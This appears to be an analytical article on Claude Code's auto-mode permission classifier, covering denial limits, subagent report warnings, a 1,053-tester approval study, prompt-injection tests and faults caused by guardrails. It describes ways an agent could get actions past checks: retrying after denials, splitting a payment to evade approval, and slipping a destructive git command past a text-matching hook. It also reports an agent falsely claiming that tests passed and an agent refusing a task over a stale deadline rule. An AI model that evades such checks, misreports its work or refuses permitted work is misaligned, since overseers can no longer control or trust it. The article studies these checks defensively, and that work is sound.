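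The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project, so a team can state its usual limits there. A limit the user mentions only in conversation can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee, which doesn't rely on the classifier.

Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the classifier cut misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but the improvement came entirely from Claude Code blocking actions when the classifier gives no verdict. Opus had refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage. On 224 permitted actions from another benchmark, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. Evaluations of a checker should therefore count missing verdicts separately from real ones.

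### After a denial

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. Most false blocks therefore cause little disruption. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 tool calls has a 55% chance of at least one false block, so ending the session each time would make long tasks impractical. The user can also approve a blocked action from a list, after which Claude may retry it.

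Continuing after a denial also gives an overreaching agent more chances to get a dangerous action past the classifier. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous attempts, each independently, there would be a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) that it allowed at least one before denying three in a row. The real risk is probably lower because successive attempts usually resemble each other. But the classifier's verdicts do vary between runs. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions when Yang and colleagues repeated their test.

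Auto mode therefore pauses after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude Code prompts the user to decide.

In March, Claude Code ended a run at either limit if no user was present. It now refuses the action and lets Claude keep working. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, and an overnight job shouldn't end because of three false blocks. But Anthropic introduced the limit to stop a compromised or overeager agent from repeatedly trying to do something the user wouldn't want, and unattended runs have lost that protection. Claude Code can run a hook after each denial, so a team could restore the protection with a script that counts denials and ends the job after too many.

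Auto mode fails closed if the classifier's reply is unreadable or another safety system refuses the request for a verdict. Such a refusal doesn't count towards the denial limits, which makes sense because it isn't evidence against the agent. Until November, some sessions with telemetry switched off used an older built-in classifier when Anthropic's server couldn't check an action. Anthropic removed that fallback, so Claude Code now asks the user or denies the action.

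Some deletions have a deadline for approval. If Claude tries to delete the user's home directory, for example, auto mode shows a prompt in the terminal for two minutes. If nobody responds, Claude Code denies the command and sends Claude instructions on what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it stops showing them and denies such commands immediately. Denial is a good default because delaying a deletion rarely does harm and the deletion might be irreversible.

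### Warnings on a subagent's report

Claude can delegate part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. The classifier reviews the assignment before the subagent starts, because the subagent would otherwise treat its parent's instructions as the user's. Attacks passed between agents in this way in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests of CaMeL. The classifier also reviews the subagent's risky actions as they happen and its whole history when it finishes.

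If the final review finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report to the parent, with a security warning at the top. If the classifier is unavailable, the report arrives with a note to verify the work before acting on it.

The subagent has already acted, so keeping its report may help the parent find out what to undo. Discarding the report after a false alarm could also waste hours of sound work. The parent's own risky actions must still pass the classifier, and the report can't mislead the classifier because it isn't part of its input.

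But the parent model reads the suspect text along with the warning, and it can ignore the warning. Labels on untrusted text were also unreliable in Weng and colleagues' tests. The classifier doesn't help either when a false report leads to no risky action, such as when the parent believes a false claim that all the tests passed and tells the user that the work is finished. Anthropic's two posts on auto mode include no measurements of how often parents heed the warnings.

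If the review finds signs that an attacker has influenced the subagent, quarantining its report would be safer than attaching a warning. A conventional program could hold the report and give the parent a list of the files the subagent changed and the commands it ran. The parent could then inspect the files, and the user could release the report if it proved harmless. A warning seems sufficient if the subagent only did more than its assignment required.

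### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor ran a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful.

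The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Anthropic's counts also show how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

As Willison points out, auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so human review would have added almost nothing. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

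The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The likely explanation is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because nearly all of them are harmless. The same may happen when clinicians override drug alerts. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50, that would explain some of the decline.

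The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and some may have assumed that no command could do real damage in a test environment. Developers protecting their own code might catch more than 13.6%. The study also used clearly dangerous commands, which are easier for a classifier to detect than breaches of the unstated limits in Yang and colleagues' tasks. The study is good evidence that people who approve many prompts miss obvious dangers, but either percentage could differ in ordinary work. In March, Anthropic wrote that for someone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

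### Flagged sessions and simulated attacks

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 for harm. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, and the account holders had agreed to share data. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

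These percentages depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 50 of them harmful, and the systems flag all 50. If they flag 794 sessions in total in manual mode and 2,083 in auto mode, the harmful shares of flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes are equally safe. Users also choose their mode, and those who follow Anthropic's advice to review production changes by hand will do more of their riskiest work in manual mode, which would make manual approval look worse. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode reduces harm.

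Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without auto mode or any other added safeguard, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. A test by Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, is more informative about the classifier. After Anthropic saw some of the attacks and strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all of them, including a set that Anthropic never saw.

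### Commands and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. The high approval rate alone does not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if that share were harmless. Users can also reject a plan because they want a different one, even if they see no danger in it.

Plans also give people more to judge than most approval prompts, which show a raw command on a single line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that plans and previews of file changes contain the most information. Approving a routine-looking prompt to run `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code the script contains, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes. That paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In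 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

Many people therefore stop reviewing commands. In a study of 16 users, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three read prompts carefully and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with nearly all permission checks off. For those users, auto mode adds review where there was none. Tools shouldn't treat repeated approvals as growing trust, since *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that such approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

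*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that reducing the number of approval prompts helps only if the remaining ones are those that matter. Its simulated reviewers became more likely to approve with each prompt. In another simulation, an agent evaded approval every time by splitting a payment into small amounts, until the researchers set a limit on the total.

The office could ask its clerk to approve a plan for the day's payments that lists every supplier, every amount and the total. A conventional program would then check each payment against the plan, with the same consistency however many there were, and block any that was not in it. The clerk would make one decision with the relevant information in view.

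### Faults caused by the guardrails

Extra checks can also introduce faults. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) recorded 118 agent failures, nearly all within six weeks, in a personal repository that Claude Code and two other agent tools edited daily. The largest group was 48 cases of outdated documentation, although a single day of audits uncovered 35 of them. The repository contained written rules for the agents, a hook that blocked dangerous commands, and automatic checks before each commit (a saved set of changes).

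The hook searched for forbidden text, so it blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command. It also missed a real `git reset --hard`, which discards unsaved work, when other options came between `git` and `reset`. In another case, an agent removed a personal identifier from a file and then wrote it into the log entry about the removal, which the secret scanner did not cover.

To stop agents from editing outdated copies, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a timer that synchronised the repository in the background. The timer sometimes ran while an agent was working, setting aside unsaved edits and then restoring them. This happened 197 times and sometimes caused conflicts, until a new check paused the timer during agent sessions.

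Hassanzadeh Aliabadi later replayed five old failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5 with and without their fixes. In one, the documentation gave the wrong number of skills (instruction files for particular tasks). This failure returned in all three runs without the fix. With the fix, a check rejected the commit and gave the exact lines and the correct count, and the agent corrected every number in both runs it completed. Three of the other failures did not return, with or without their fixes.

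The agent declined the fifth task in all six runs because a different guardrail required it to postpone non-essential work when a deadline was near. The replay used an old copy of the repository but the computer's current date, so old deadlines looked urgent.

The log covers one person's repository, and three runs per condition can't show that a failure no longer happens. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and testing the rule again after an upgrade. That is a sensible way to retire rules about style or time estimates, but rules against irreversible actions need stronger evidence. If a new model ran a destructive command once in 1,000 sessions, three replays would miss it 99.7% of the time.
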